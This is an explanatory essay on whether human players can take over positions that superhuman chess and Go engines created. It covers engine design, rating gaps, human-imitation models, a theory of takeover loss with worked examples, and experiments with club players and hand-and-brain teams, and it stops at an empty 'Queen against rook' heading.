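# Can people take over from superhuman chess and Go engines?

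## Superhuman chess and Go engines, and what taking over from one involves

A chess or Go engine is a computer program that chooses moves. The best engines have been stronger than any person since about 2005 in chess and since 2016 or 2017 in Go. People practise against engines, check their own games with them and memorise engine moves before tournaments, so they often end up in positions they might never have reached on their own. A *takeover* begins when the engine stops helping in such a position and a person, or a weaker program standing in for a person, has to choose the next moves.

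Grandmasters often face a mild version of this. According to the technology site TechSpot, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine. When the opponent plays a move outside those lines, they have to think for themselves. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical preparation "hitting spacebar", after the key that makes the software play the engine's top move, and a player who has prepared that way can lose without understanding why. Some opponents now try to bring this about. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu met the Ruy Lopez, a very old opening, with a reply that engines had long marked as inferior. His opponent had to start thinking early, and lost. One game is weak evidence that the tactic works in general, but it does show that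 strong players expect taking over to be hard.

### The games and the engines

In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no legal move can save it. Games between strong players rarely reach checkmate because the losing side resigns first. Many games end in a draw, and most experts believe that perfect play by both sides would always produce one. A win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. Players measure material in pawns, the weakest piece. A knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

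Go has simpler rules than chess and a bigger board. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to an enemy group captures it. When both players pass, the one who controls more of the board wins. White receives a few points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent draws. The margin of victory doesn't matter, so a careful player who is ahead will give up points to make the win safer.

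An engine picks its move by combining search with evaluation. It searches by playing out possible continuations (a move, a reply, a reply to the reply), which form a branching tree of future positions. No computer can follow the whole tree to the end of the game, so the engine stops partway and evaluates the position it has reached by giving it a score. It then works backwards, assuming that each side plays its best move at every branch. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, uses alpha–beta search, which drops a branch as soon as it provably cannot beat one already examined. Stockfish also plays out pending captures before evaluating, because counting pieces in the middle of an exchange would be misleading.

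The other main design comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose descendants include Leela in chess and KataGo in Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules and had it learn by playing itself. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search then simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good estimates so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. This search is far more selective than Stockfish's. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and in a 100-game match between them it won 28 games and lost none. The two designs have since grown closer, as Stockfish's developers replaced its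 hand-written evaluation rules with a neural network, partly in 2020 and completely in 2023.

Chess engines traditionally gave their evaluation of a position in pawns, so that +1.0 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Stockfish still uses this unit, but +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances of winning and losing, with a draw almost certain. AlphaZero's estimate amounts to an *expected score*, the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Go engines usually report a win probability, and KataGo also estimates the margin in points. A logistic (S-shaped) curve converts pawns into expected score, but according to course notes from the University at Buffalo, its slope depends on the players' ratings, so an extra pawn changes the expected score by a different amount for beginners than for masters.

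An engine's evaluation estimates what should happen if both sides play on at the engine's strength. AlphaZero learned its estimates by playing against itself. Engines assume perfect play, according to TechSpot, and ignore how hard a decision is for a fallible player. An evaluation of 0.0 can describe an endgame that any club player would draw, or a position in which one side has to find the only saving move five times in a row.

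### Ratings and the gap

The strength of a player has its own number, the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Ratings go up with good results and down with bad ones, and only the differences between them carry meaning. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A's rating is 200 points higher. The exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.316, and $E_A$ is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over 100 games, A should score about 76 points, counting each draw as half a point.

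Computers overtook people in chess earlier than in Go. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. The match was close, and leading grandmasters still drew matches against computers for some years afterwards. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates definitively superhuman chess to 2005. Go took longer, largely because nobody managed to write good rules by hand for evaluating positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned to evaluate positions instead, beat Lee Sedol, one of the most successful players of the era, by 4 to 1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by 3 to 0. By the end of that year, Silver and colleagues had found that AlphaZero needed only eight hours of training to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

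Magnus Carlsen led the world chess rankings in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, his lowest since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines against one another, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026. Under the Elo formula, that difference of about 846 points means Carlsen would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

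The gap is enormous, but that figure is only approximate, because an Elo rating only compares players within the pool that produced it. Carlsen earned 2804 against people, and Stockfish earned 3650 against engines. Even for the same program, ratings can differ by hundreds of points. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) covers two chess variants that shuffle the starting pieces, and lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one and 3829 in the other. Games between top players and top engines would settle the matter, but they are rare. In August 2014 Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. He had help from an older engine, Rybka, in two of them, and had the white pieces and a pawn's head start in the other two. Stockfish won each pair by 1½ to ½. It has improved a great deal since then, gaining as much as 44 points from version 18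 to version 19 alone, in September 2026, in tests by Stockfish (2026).

### Programs that imitate people

To find out how a person would fare in a position, researchers often use a *human-like model*, a program that learns from human games to play the moves people of a given rating would play. An engine weakened to the same rating does not work as a substitute, because its mistakes differ from the ones people make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could search, and checked how often each one predicted the moves of players on the website Lichess. The strongest versions generally did best, even at predicting the moves of rather weak players.

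Their alternative was Maia. It has the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but it learns from games between people instead of games against itself. It does no search; the network predicts the move a person is likely to make. They trained nine copies, each on games from a different rating band, and each copy predicted best near its own band. A later version, Maia-2, does the same job in a single model with a rating setting. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of how Maia-2 represents skill, varies this setting across eleven levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, while keeping the position fixed. No experiment with volunteers can do that, because a person has one rating, gets tired, and can see a position for the first time only once.

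The newest model in the series is Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (2026). It was trained on Lichess blitz games, which give each player a few minutes, from January 2023 to July 2025. *Amadeus* (2026) reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly, and *Matilda* (2026) describes it as the most accurate predictor of human moves. For Go, KataGo has a similar human-imitation network, which users can set to a playing strength and a historical era.

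A score of 57.1% is better than it sounds, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves and no model could match both. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that move accuracy misses the natural variability of human decisions. A model that always plays the most common move may leave out the occasional blunders that lose real games, and it will then look better at takeovers than the people it copies. The training data also lean towards fast online games, and Maia-3's developers removed moves made in severe time trouble. Maia-2 puts everyone rated 2000 or above in one category, so a good club player and a grandmaster share a setting. Results from these models are probably a fair guide to ordinary players in quick games, but they are a weaker guide to a grandmaster with two hours on the clock.

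### What a successful takeover needs

A takeover can fail for three separate reasons, which people tend to confuse. The person may have lost the skill, the position may be too hard for any person, or the person may step in at the wrong moment or not at all.

The most familiar worry is that players who lean on engines for years might lose the skill of thinking for themselves, though they might instead learn from the engines and improve. Researchers can test this with decades of human games, by having one engine grade the moves people made before and after strong engines arrived. But people reached the positions in those games mostly by their own choices, so the records can show that human skill has survived without showing whether it is enough to take over a position an engine created.

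Whether people can play the position they inherit is a separate question, since even a world champion may fail in a position that is sound only if played with an engine's precision. Theoretical work addresses this question by working out how a position's value depends on who plays on from it. Experiments test it by having players continue after an engine's move, or by having experts play endings that only machines have mastered. Simulations with human-like models supply far more games than any experiment could, but they are subject to the doubts above about how human the models are. Ordinary game records also help when they show how often people win positions that an engine evaluates as winning.

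A person also has to judge when to take over. Someone who could play the position well may trust the engine for too long, or may overrule it when it was right. The evidence comes from the tournament results of *centaurs*, teams in which a person works with one or more engines and makes the final choice, and from case studies of engine errors that people could see. Case studies show that people can sometimes spot an engine's errors, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people write up the striking errors.

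Centaur play is assistance, which is easy to mistake for takeover. The engine remains available to check the person's next idea and repair the damage from the last one, so a good result may owe nothing to the person's own play. Nakamura's two games with Rybka's help were assisted in this way, so they are little evidence of how he would have managed if Rybka had set up the position and he had then continued without its help.

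Cheating falls between assistance and taking over. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) looks at players who secretly consult an engine for only a few moves in a game, and cites earlier analyses in which occasional, well-timed help had a disproportionate effect on results. Over the whole game this is assistance, but after each borrowed move the player has to continue alone, at least for a while, from a position the engine chose.

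## Theory: a position's value depends on who plays on

A move copied from an engine is worth more to a player who can follow it up than to one who cannot. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that produced AlphaZero, has standard terms for this.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for any position, either a single move or a probability for each legal move. Stockfish follows a policy, and so, roughly, does a club player, who in some position might castle 70% of the time and sacrifice a knight 5% of the time. The *value* of a position under a policy is the average score of a player who follows that policy from there to the end of the game. A different policy gives a different average, so *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, recommends including the policy in the symbol for value. The value of a *move*, called Q, is the average score of a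 player who makes that move and then follows the policy.

In symbols, let $s$ be a position, $a$ a move, $\pi$ the player's policy and $\sigma$ the opponent's. Chess pays out only at the end of the game, so

$$Q^{\pi,\sigma}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi,\sigma}(s')\right], \qquad V^{\pi,\sigma}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi,\sigma}(s,a)$$

where $s'$ is the position after the move and the opponent's reply, and the value of a finished game is its score. In words, a move is worth the average of the positions it can lead to, and a position is worth the average of its moves, weighted by how often the player chooses each one. A perfect player always chooses the best move, so for that player the position is worth as much as its best move. For anyone else it is usually worth less, because some of the weight falls on worse moves.

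In these terms, an engine's evaluation is a position's value under the engine's own policy, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes of a chess network that learned from self-play. The engine also chooses its moves on the assumption that play will continue at its own level. *Gambits* (2021), a study of openings that offer material, defines the Q of optimal play as the value of making a move and then playing optimally. The move with the highest Q is best for a player who will keep making engine-quality moves, but it may be a poor choice for anyone else.

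### Takeover loss and the opponent

Write $E$ for the engine's policy and $H$ for the person's. The engine value of a position is $V^{E,\sigma}(s)$, the human value is $V^{H,\sigma}(s)$, and the *takeover loss* is the difference:

$$L^{\sigma}(s) = V^{E,\sigma}(s) - V^{H,\sigma}(s)$$

Both terms use the same $\sigma$ because the comparison makes sense only against the same opponent. A club player who takes over a slightly worse endgame may hold it nine times in ten against another club player but never against Stockfish. If Stockfish scores 0.5 from a position against itself, and a person scores 0.6 from it against a beginner, the person has not outplayed Stockfish. Stockfish's documentation similarly warns that a player with a negative evaluation can still win against a weak opponent.

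The opponent also affects which move is best. Under perfect play, a chess position can only be a win, a draw or a loss. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, describe a player choosing between two moves that both keep the draw, one of which makes the opponent far more likely to go wrong. Choosing that move is called speculative play. An engine that treats the two moves as equal may pick the other one, so a person who sets traps could outscore it against a weak opponent. So takeover loss, which is usually positive, can be negative.

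Leela's developers have tried to make its evaluation account for who is playing. Lc0 (2023), the announcement of version 0.30.0, describes settings that adjust the predicted chances of a win, draw and loss to both players' ratings. This makes the forecast more realistic, but the search still finds combinations that players with those ratings would miss, so the result lies somewhere between engine value and human value.

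Game records confirm that a position's engine value does not determine how people will score from it. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) compared the results of Lichess games with what the players' ratings predicted, using 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Some positions favoured White and others Black, typically by about two percentage points, and these differences mostly reappeared among a separate set of accounts. The effect is small and may partly reflect which players choose which openings. It also does not measure what is lost when a person takes over from an engine, because people were playing both sides.

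### A worked example

Suppose a player has to choose between two moves against a given opponent. The numbers are invented. Move A is worth 0.75 with perfect play, but the player must then find three exact moves in a row. The player finds each of them 60% of the time, and any slip drops the value to 0.20. The chance of finding all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, so the human value after A is

$$0.216 \times 0.75 + 0.784 \times 0.20 \approx 0.32$$

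Move B is worth only 0.60 with perfect play. It also needs three good moves, and a slip again drops the value to 0.20, but the player finds each of them 95% of the time. The chance of finding all three is about 0.857, and the human value is

$$0.857 \times 0.60 + 0.143 \times 0.20 \approx 0.54$$

An engine would choose A, which is better by 0.15 if the engine plays on. The person should choose B, which is better by 0.22 if the person plays on. The takeover loss is 0.43 after A and 0.06 after B.

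More generally, if a move is worth $v$ with perfect play and $x$ after a slip, and the player must find $n$ exact moves with probability $p$ each, the takeover loss is

$$L = (v - x)\,(1 - p^n)$$

The loss grows as mistakes become more damaging or more likely. The number of moves a player must find matters as much as how hard each one is. A player who finds each move 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of finding twenty in a row, which is the same as the chance of finding two in a row at 60% each.

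The formula also suggests that the loss should shrink as the player's skill increases. In the table, the player's chance of finding A's exact moves rises while everything else stays fixed.

| Chance of finding each exact move after A | Human value after A | Takeover loss after A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 85% | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.00 |

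If B stays at 0.54, A becomes the better choice once the player finds each of A's moves about 85% of the time. A real player who improved that much would probably get better at B's moves too. If the player never slipped after B, they would have to find each of A's moves about 90% of the time for A to be better.

The same should hold outside the example, because a person whose policy approaches the engine's must end up with the engine's score. But takeover loss need not fall steadily as the person improves. Anderson and colleagues studied endings with at most six pieces, where an endgame database (a complete table of perfect play) shows whether a move threw away a win or a draw. Such blunders became rarer as ratings rose, but the danger of the position mattered more than the player's skill. In three-minute online games, raising the share of legal moves that were blunders by 0.2 added more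 errors than an extra 600 rating points removed. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and Anderson and colleagues could not explain this as deliberate risk-taking. So takeover loss probably falls with skill on average, but it may not fall in every position.

### If the machine moves only once

In the example, a helper who could make one move for the player should choose B. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turn this into a general result. They consider a machine that may override a person's move once in a game. After that the person makes every remaining move, so each candidate move is worth exactly its Q under the person's policy. The best override is therefore the move that maximises human value:

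$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a Q^{H,\sigma}(s,a)$$

The gain from overriding with move $a$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{H,\sigma}(s,a) - V^{H,\sigma}(s)$$

The best override never lowers the expected score, because $V^{H,\sigma}(s)$ is an average over the moves the person might have played. Overriding with the move the engine rates highest can lower it a lot. Suppose the person in the example would choose B nine times in ten and A otherwise. The position is then worth about 0.52. Overriding with B raises the expected score by 0.02, and overriding with A lowers it by 0.20.

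This result applies directly to a takeover, because the engine makes one last move and the person plays the rest of the game. The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it assumes we know what each position is worth when that person plays on, which nobody can look up. Narayanan and colleagues estimate these values with a human-like model, and they tested the idea in simulations and with 20 players.

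A machine that can play only one move also has to choose when to play it. It can't see the rest of the game, so it has to weigh the gain available now against the chance of a larger one later, which mathematicians call an optimal stopping problem. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* applies a rule of this kind to cheating. The rule estimates how much a strong move now would improve the final result if both sides then played weakly, and intervenes if that is at least the gain expected from waiting, plus a margin. The strong move is still the engine's top choice, so the rule improves the timing but doesn't test whether a different move would suit the weak player better.

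### If the machine will move again

The single-move result fails when the machine will play again later in the game. Human value assumes the person plays the rest of the game, so it is too low for moves whose difficult follow-up the machine would handle. If the machine will make all three moves after A, A is worth 0.75 and is better than B. If it will make only two of them, A is worth 0.53, less than the 0.58 B is worth with the same help.

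A position should be valued under the policy that the person and the machine form together. But that policy includes the machine's later choices, which are part of what has to be calculated. Narayanan and colleagues approximate by still using human value, as if the person would play the rest alone. They let the machine intervene wherever the estimated gain is large enough, up to a limit on how often it may do so. If interventions are rare, the games stay close to the ones the person would have played alone, and the error should be small. The error grows as the machine makes more of the moves, and in their simulations the engine's own choices eventually did better.

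If the number of remaining machine moves is known, one can calculate a position's value exactly by working backwards from the last. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* does this for two moves, valuing the first partly by the opportunities it leaves for the second. Even with two moves, the estimates become less reliable, because they come from weak players' games and a strong move can lead to positions that those players seldom reach.

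Another solvable case is a machine that takes each turn with a fixed probability $\theta$. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study a person who follows a machine's advice with that probability and otherwise falls back on old habits, which comes to the same thing mathematically. In the notation used here, with the opponent fixed, the value of a position satisfies

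$$V(s) = \theta \max_a Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_a \pi_H(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the person's policy and Q assumes that the same mixture continues after the move. A computer can solve this by starting with a guess for $V$ and repeatedly feeding the result back in. With $\theta = 0$ the solution is the human value, and with $\theta = 1$ it is the value of perfect play. In the worked example, A becomes the better move once the machine takes about 72% of the turns.

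### When the engine's choice is also the person's

Another move is better for the person than the engine's top move only if its takeover loss is smaller by more than the difference between the engine's evaluations of the two moves. A large takeover loss alone is therefore not a reason to avoid the engine's move. If the loss were 0.30 after every move, the engine's top move would still be best. In the example, the engine rates A 0.15 higher than B, but the takeover loss is 0.37 larger after A, so B is better for the person.

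The two choices should therefore agree when one move is far better than the rest, as when the opponent has just captured a queen and only one move recaptures. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) call the difference in value between the best move and the alternative the *action gap*. When the gap is large, even rough value estimates identify the best move. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses an exact version of this idea. If no move's value shifts by more than some amount, the top choice can change only where the gap is at most twice that amount. For a grandmaster in a simple position, this bound may be enough to show that the two choices agree. For the player in the example, values shift by as much as 0.43, so the bound allows a change wherever the gap is 0.86 or less and rules out very little.

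Theory also doesn't establish how common the disagreements are. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that the usual best advice remains best if the person follows it often enough, but how often is enough depends on the problem and on the person's habits. In their example of maintaining a machine, a person who otherwise never repairs it has to follow the advice at least 88% of the time. If the person at least repairs it after a breakdown, the same advice stays within 0.5% of the best result as long as they follow it at least about 35% of the time. They also constructed problems in which ignoring the person's habits makes the result worse by an arbitrarily large amount. In one small example, the advised route earns a little extra but passes through a state where the person's habit is disastrous, and anyone who follows the advice some of the time, but less than 95%, does worse than someone who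 ignores it. In chess, the loss is limited to one point per game, but having to find a long enough run of exact moves could lose a person nearly all of it.

In other tasks, the best choice depends much less on how well the player continues. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, examined 155 computer tasks, mostly short versions of video games, for which they could calculate every value exactly. In about two-thirds of the tasks, a player who always chose the action that would be best if all later play were random would play perfectly. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added chance events and found that the same method came within 5% of the best possible result in more than half of the tasks. Random play is far worse than any club player's, so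 the best choice can clearly stay the same even when the follow-up is very weak. But these are single-player tasks, with no opponent trying to exploit mistakes, so the proportions cannot be applied to chess or Go.

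## Experiments: players who continue after an engine's move

We can't work out from theory how much a chess player loses by playing on from the engine's preferred move, so it has to be measured. Narayanan and colleagues did this in simulation and then with 20 club players, each of whom continued 30 games from immediately after a move they had not chosen. Theirs appears to be the only experiment in which people play on from both an engine's move and the alternatives to it.

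### Half a million simulated positions

To simulate the player, Narayanan and colleagues further trained a network from Leela's developers on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games, with the player's rating as an extra input. They drew equally on every rating band from 400 to 2900, so the rare ratings at both ends counted as much as the common ones in the middle. Given a position and a rating, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of human value, which is the forecast result if people with that rating play on.

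They then took 100,000 random positions from games at each of five ratings (800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400). In each position, they compared the player's actual move, Stockfish's top choice, and the move with the highest estimated human value. After each move, the network finished the game 64 times, playing both sides at the player's rating.

The human-value move did best at every rating. It beat Stockfish's move by over 2 percentage points at 800 and by about 0.3 at 2400. For evenly matched players, a gain of 2 percentage points is equivalent to being rated about 14 points higher, and a gain of 0.3 to about 2 points higher. These gains are modest, but they come from changing one move at a random moment, and at many moments the choice of move hardly matters.

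It is unsurprising that the human-value move scored higher. Theory guarantees this when the estimates are right, and here the same network supplied the estimates and played the games. If the network overestimates how well a 1200-rated player defends a bad endgame, that error can affect both the choice of move and its score, and the simulation cannot reveal it. The size of the gap is more informative, as is the fact that it shrinks as the players get stronger.

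A network trained on human games may also stop playing like a person in positions an engine has helped to create. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested this for Maia by teaming it with Leela against Stockfish and choosing at random between their two recommendations at each move. Maia kept several human habits, capturing, giving check and castling more readily than Leela. But it showed no particular reluctance to move pieces backwards, a bias that earlier work had documented in people. These results are mildly reassuring about Maia's style, but they are little evidence about its blunders, which matter more in a takeover.

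### When the machine keeps helping

In another set of simulations, the machine could step in whenever the estimated gain exceeded a threshold, so it helped less often when the threshold was higher. Narayanan and colleagues ran 2,560 games from the normal starting position for every combination of rating, threshold and type of move.

As expected, human-value moves did better than Stockfish's when help was rare and worse when it was frequent, but the point at which Stockfish's moves became better depended heavily on the player's rating. Human-value moves stayed ahead until the machine was making about half of the moves for an 800-rated player, but only about 5%, or two moves in a game of forty, for a 2400-rated player. This is probably because a weak player who makes every other move still has many chances to ruin a delicate position, while a strong player ruins fewer of them and so keeps more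 of the advantage that Stockfish's moves give.

When the machine was making about 5% of the moves, Narayanan and colleagues found that the kinds of positions where it stepped in changed with the player's rating. For 800-rated players, an exposed enemy king was about 19 percentage points more common in those positions than in the rest. For 2400-rated players, king safety was no longer among the ten largest differences. The largest involved material and passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn in their way as they advance to become queens. The researchers cautiously suggest that weak players need help to finish an attack that strong players can finish alone, but their analysis only finds correlations. If they are right, a weak player who takes over from an engine may fail to win even an obviously winning position.

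### Twenty club players

Gaps as small as the simulated ones would take tens of thousands of human games to detect, so Narayanan and colleagues looked for positions where the gap should be large. At each of the five ratings, they randomly picked 20 positions from those where they expected the human-value move to beat both Stockfish's move and the network's imitation of the player by at least 20 percentage points.

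They recruited the players through local chess clubs and converted their online ratings to a common scale, because each website and speed of play uses its own scale. Each player received 30 positions from the two rating levels nearest their own. In each position, one of the three moves had already been played, chosen at random so that everyone played ten games after each type. The player then finished the game against the human-like network, set to the rating of the position, with three minutes on the clock plus two seconds a move. The whole session took about an hour, so most games must have gone quickly.

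The players did not choose the first move, so every game was strictly a takeover. This includes the games meant as a baseline, where the "human" move was the one somebody else had made in the original game. The experiment therefore compares three inherited positions with one another, rather than comparing an inherited position with one the player had thought through from the start of the game.

| Rating of players | Players | Games after each type of move | Human-value move compared with Stockfish's |
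|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1600 | 7 | 70 | Better by more than 35 percentage points |
| 1600–2000 | 6 | 60 | Significantly better |
| 2000–2400 | 7 | 70 | No difference found |

In both groups below 2000, the human-value move also did significantly better than the original player's move (p < 0.001, in a test that allowed for differences between the players).

Seventy games is a small sample, but it is enough to detect an effect this big. If we treat the games as independent, the difference between two 70-game averages has a margin of error of about ±16 percentage points. The gap in the weakest group is more than twice that, so in these positions Stockfish's top move was a bad one for those players to continue from.

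The result for the top group is harder to interpret. The network had predicted a gap of at least 20 percentage points there too, but none appeared. With the same margin of error, a true gap of 20 points is unlikely, but one of 10 could easily have been missed. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that their simulations may underestimate how well strong players follow up Stockfish's moves, and possibly overestimate how well weak players do. They also point out that strong players are especially hard to imitate. Selection may have contributed too, because positions chosen for their large predicted gaps will tend to include some where the prediction was too high.

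The trend across the three groups fits the idea that takeover loss falls with skill, but skill was not the only difference between the groups. The stronger players also faced stronger opponents and mostly had different positions from the weaker ones. Giving the same positions to players of every rating would separate the effect of skill from that of the position.

Narayanan and colleagues report tests of the human-value move against both Stockfish's move and the original human move, but no test of those two against each other. The study therefore does not establish whether Stockfish's move left the players worse off than the original human move would have, or only helped them less than it could have. Harm is possible in principle. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, showed in a toy environment that suggesting the optimal action can produce worse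 results than offering no help.

### How common such positions are

The players saw only positions chosen for a large predicted gap, so the difference of 35 percentage points doesn't measure the gap in an average position. It does show that in some positions, an engine's best move is a poor choice if an ordinary player has to continue the game.

The simulations give a rough upper limit on how common positions with a gap of 20 percentage points or more are. Suppose the human-value move is never worse than Stockfish's for the player who has to continue. If the average gap at 2400 is 0.3 points, at most 1.5% of positions can have a gap that large, because a larger share would push the average above 0.3 even if every other gap were zero. At 800, where the average gap is at most about 2.5 points, the same reasoning gives a limit of 12.5%. The real shares are probably well below these limits, since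 small gaps must account for part of the average. Still, a player who copied the engine on several moves in a game would have several chances of meeting such a position.

These ceilings apply to positions from ordinary human games in which the engine has made a single move. A person who takes over after an engine has played twenty moves faces a position less familiar to human players, and the experiment doesn't measure how much harder that is. The engine might also have built up such a large advantage by then that the person could make a few mistakes and still win.

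The results also depend on the opponent. The human-like network played both sides in the simulations, and the volunteers replaced it on only one side, so the experiment tested only half of the prediction. A move can have a high human value because it sets a trap that the network tends to fall into. Real opponents might fall into it less often, which would make the measured gap too large. Against a superhuman opponent, the gap would probably almost vanish, because an 800-rated player would lose after any of the three moves.

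The experiment also did not measure takeover loss, since that would have required Stockfish to play on against the same opponents. Unless the position was already hopeless, Stockfish would presumably have beaten an amateur-level opponent after either move. If so, nearly all of the gap of more than 35 percentage points in the weakest group is a difference in takeover loss.

### Sharing moves with a human-like partner

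People have also played alongside a program in *hand-and-brain* chess, a variant for teams of two. On each turn, the "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which legal move to make with a piece of that type. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, paired 21 members of a chess club with Maia and let them choose their role afresh on every turn. (Programs have played the same format with each other, as in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024).)

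The players' ratings ran from 400 to 2200. Maia always played at 1500, but the players knew only that their partner was an AI. After practising on four positions that Stockfish evaluated as about equal, each played one full game against a program rated close to their own level. They won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Over 1,167 moves, they chose to play the hand slightly more often than the brain, and they switched roles on about a third of their turns.

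Moves made just after a switch were worse, losing an average of 0.79 pawns by Stockfish's evaluation, against 0.60 when the player kept the same role. Handing over control mid-game may have caused this, and some players did complain of the extra work. One described the brain's job as "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and also guessing what Maia would do with it. But the switches were not assigned at random. Players may have switched because they were already in difficulty, and after a switch to the brain, Maia picked the actual move.

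Across all 21 players, Nargund and colleagues found no significant difference in how critical the position was before a switch of roles. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* had reported that players switched when the position became critical, but it drew on an earlier stage of the project with eight players. In the full group, players did look more widely over the board before switching, which suggests that they were less sure what to do, whatever the objective state of the game.

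The interviews are more useful for understanding takeovers, because they show how people decided whether to rely on the program. Several players first assumed that Maia was competent, or even better than they were. One lost a knight because of an early move by Maia and from then on chose roles that limited the damage it could do. Another became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. A third said they had no idea how good it was but kept relying on it because it might be calculating further ahead. Maia's strength setting was the same in all of these games. Players' average trust was 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who won tended to report more trust, but with so few players the difference could be due to chance.

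This study is weaker evidence about takeover than the 600 games. Maia at 1500 plays at the level of an intermediate club player, below some of its partners, so no one took over a position that a superhuman program had chosen. The program also stayed available throughout, so the study tested assistance rather than takeover, and no one played alone for comparison. The study does suggest that people judge a program's ability from a few memorable moves, which is a poor basis for deciding when to overrule it.

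### Neighbouring experiments

Few other experiments come close to testing how well players continue after an engine's move. In *Turing tests in chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 players each play eight blitz games from prepared positions against a person, Maia, a weakened Stockfish or Stockfish at full strength. They tested whether players could tell which kind of opponent they faced, so the games don't show how well people handle a position that an engine has chosen. *Research platform overview* describes a 12-week training experiment with more than 200 chess-club students, some of whom could press a button to reveal a good move. Those students sometimes had to continue after a move the machine had supplied, but the experiment measured how much they learned during the training, not how well they played in those positions.

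The closest work in preparation is an experiment announced by Park, who found that some positions Stockfish rates as equal favour one side in human games. The side that tends to score worse also spends longer thinking, as one would expect if its task were harder. The experiment will assign players at random to both sides of a position, so that the result no longer depends on who chooses which opening. It would show whether a position can be harder for people on one side even though the engine rates it as equal. If it uses the same openings, though, players will start from positions that many people already reach.

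## Experiments: experts playing positions mastered only by machines

The club players in the 600 games had about an hour and no chance to prepare. An expert who could study a machine's positions for months might do much better. Chess endings are good for testing this because a computer can work out perfect play when only a few pieces are left, so researchers can compare every human move with it.

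### Building an endgame database

An endgame database covers every arrangement of a given set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. A program builds it backwards from checkmate. It first labels as lost every position in which the player to move is in checkmate. If a player can move into one of these, the position before that move is a win in one. If every legal move in a position leads to a win for the opponent, that position is lost too, and the program records how long the defender can hold out. It repeats these steps until it can label nothing more, and the positions left over are draws. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program needs the databases for those endings first.

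The finished table gives the exact result of each position and the number of moves to reach it, so it has none of the uncertainty of an engine's evaluation. It is also far too big to memorise. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, worked out the size for queen against two bishops. Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in about a billion ways, but many of these are the same position rotated or reflected. Allowing for that, the two kings have only 462 distinct placements. One bishop moves only on light squares and the other only on dark ones, so each has 32 squares, and the queen has 64. The total is

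$$462 \times 32 \times 32 \times 64 = 30{,}277{,}632$$

positions, each of which needs one entry with White to move and another with Black to move.

### Queen against rook

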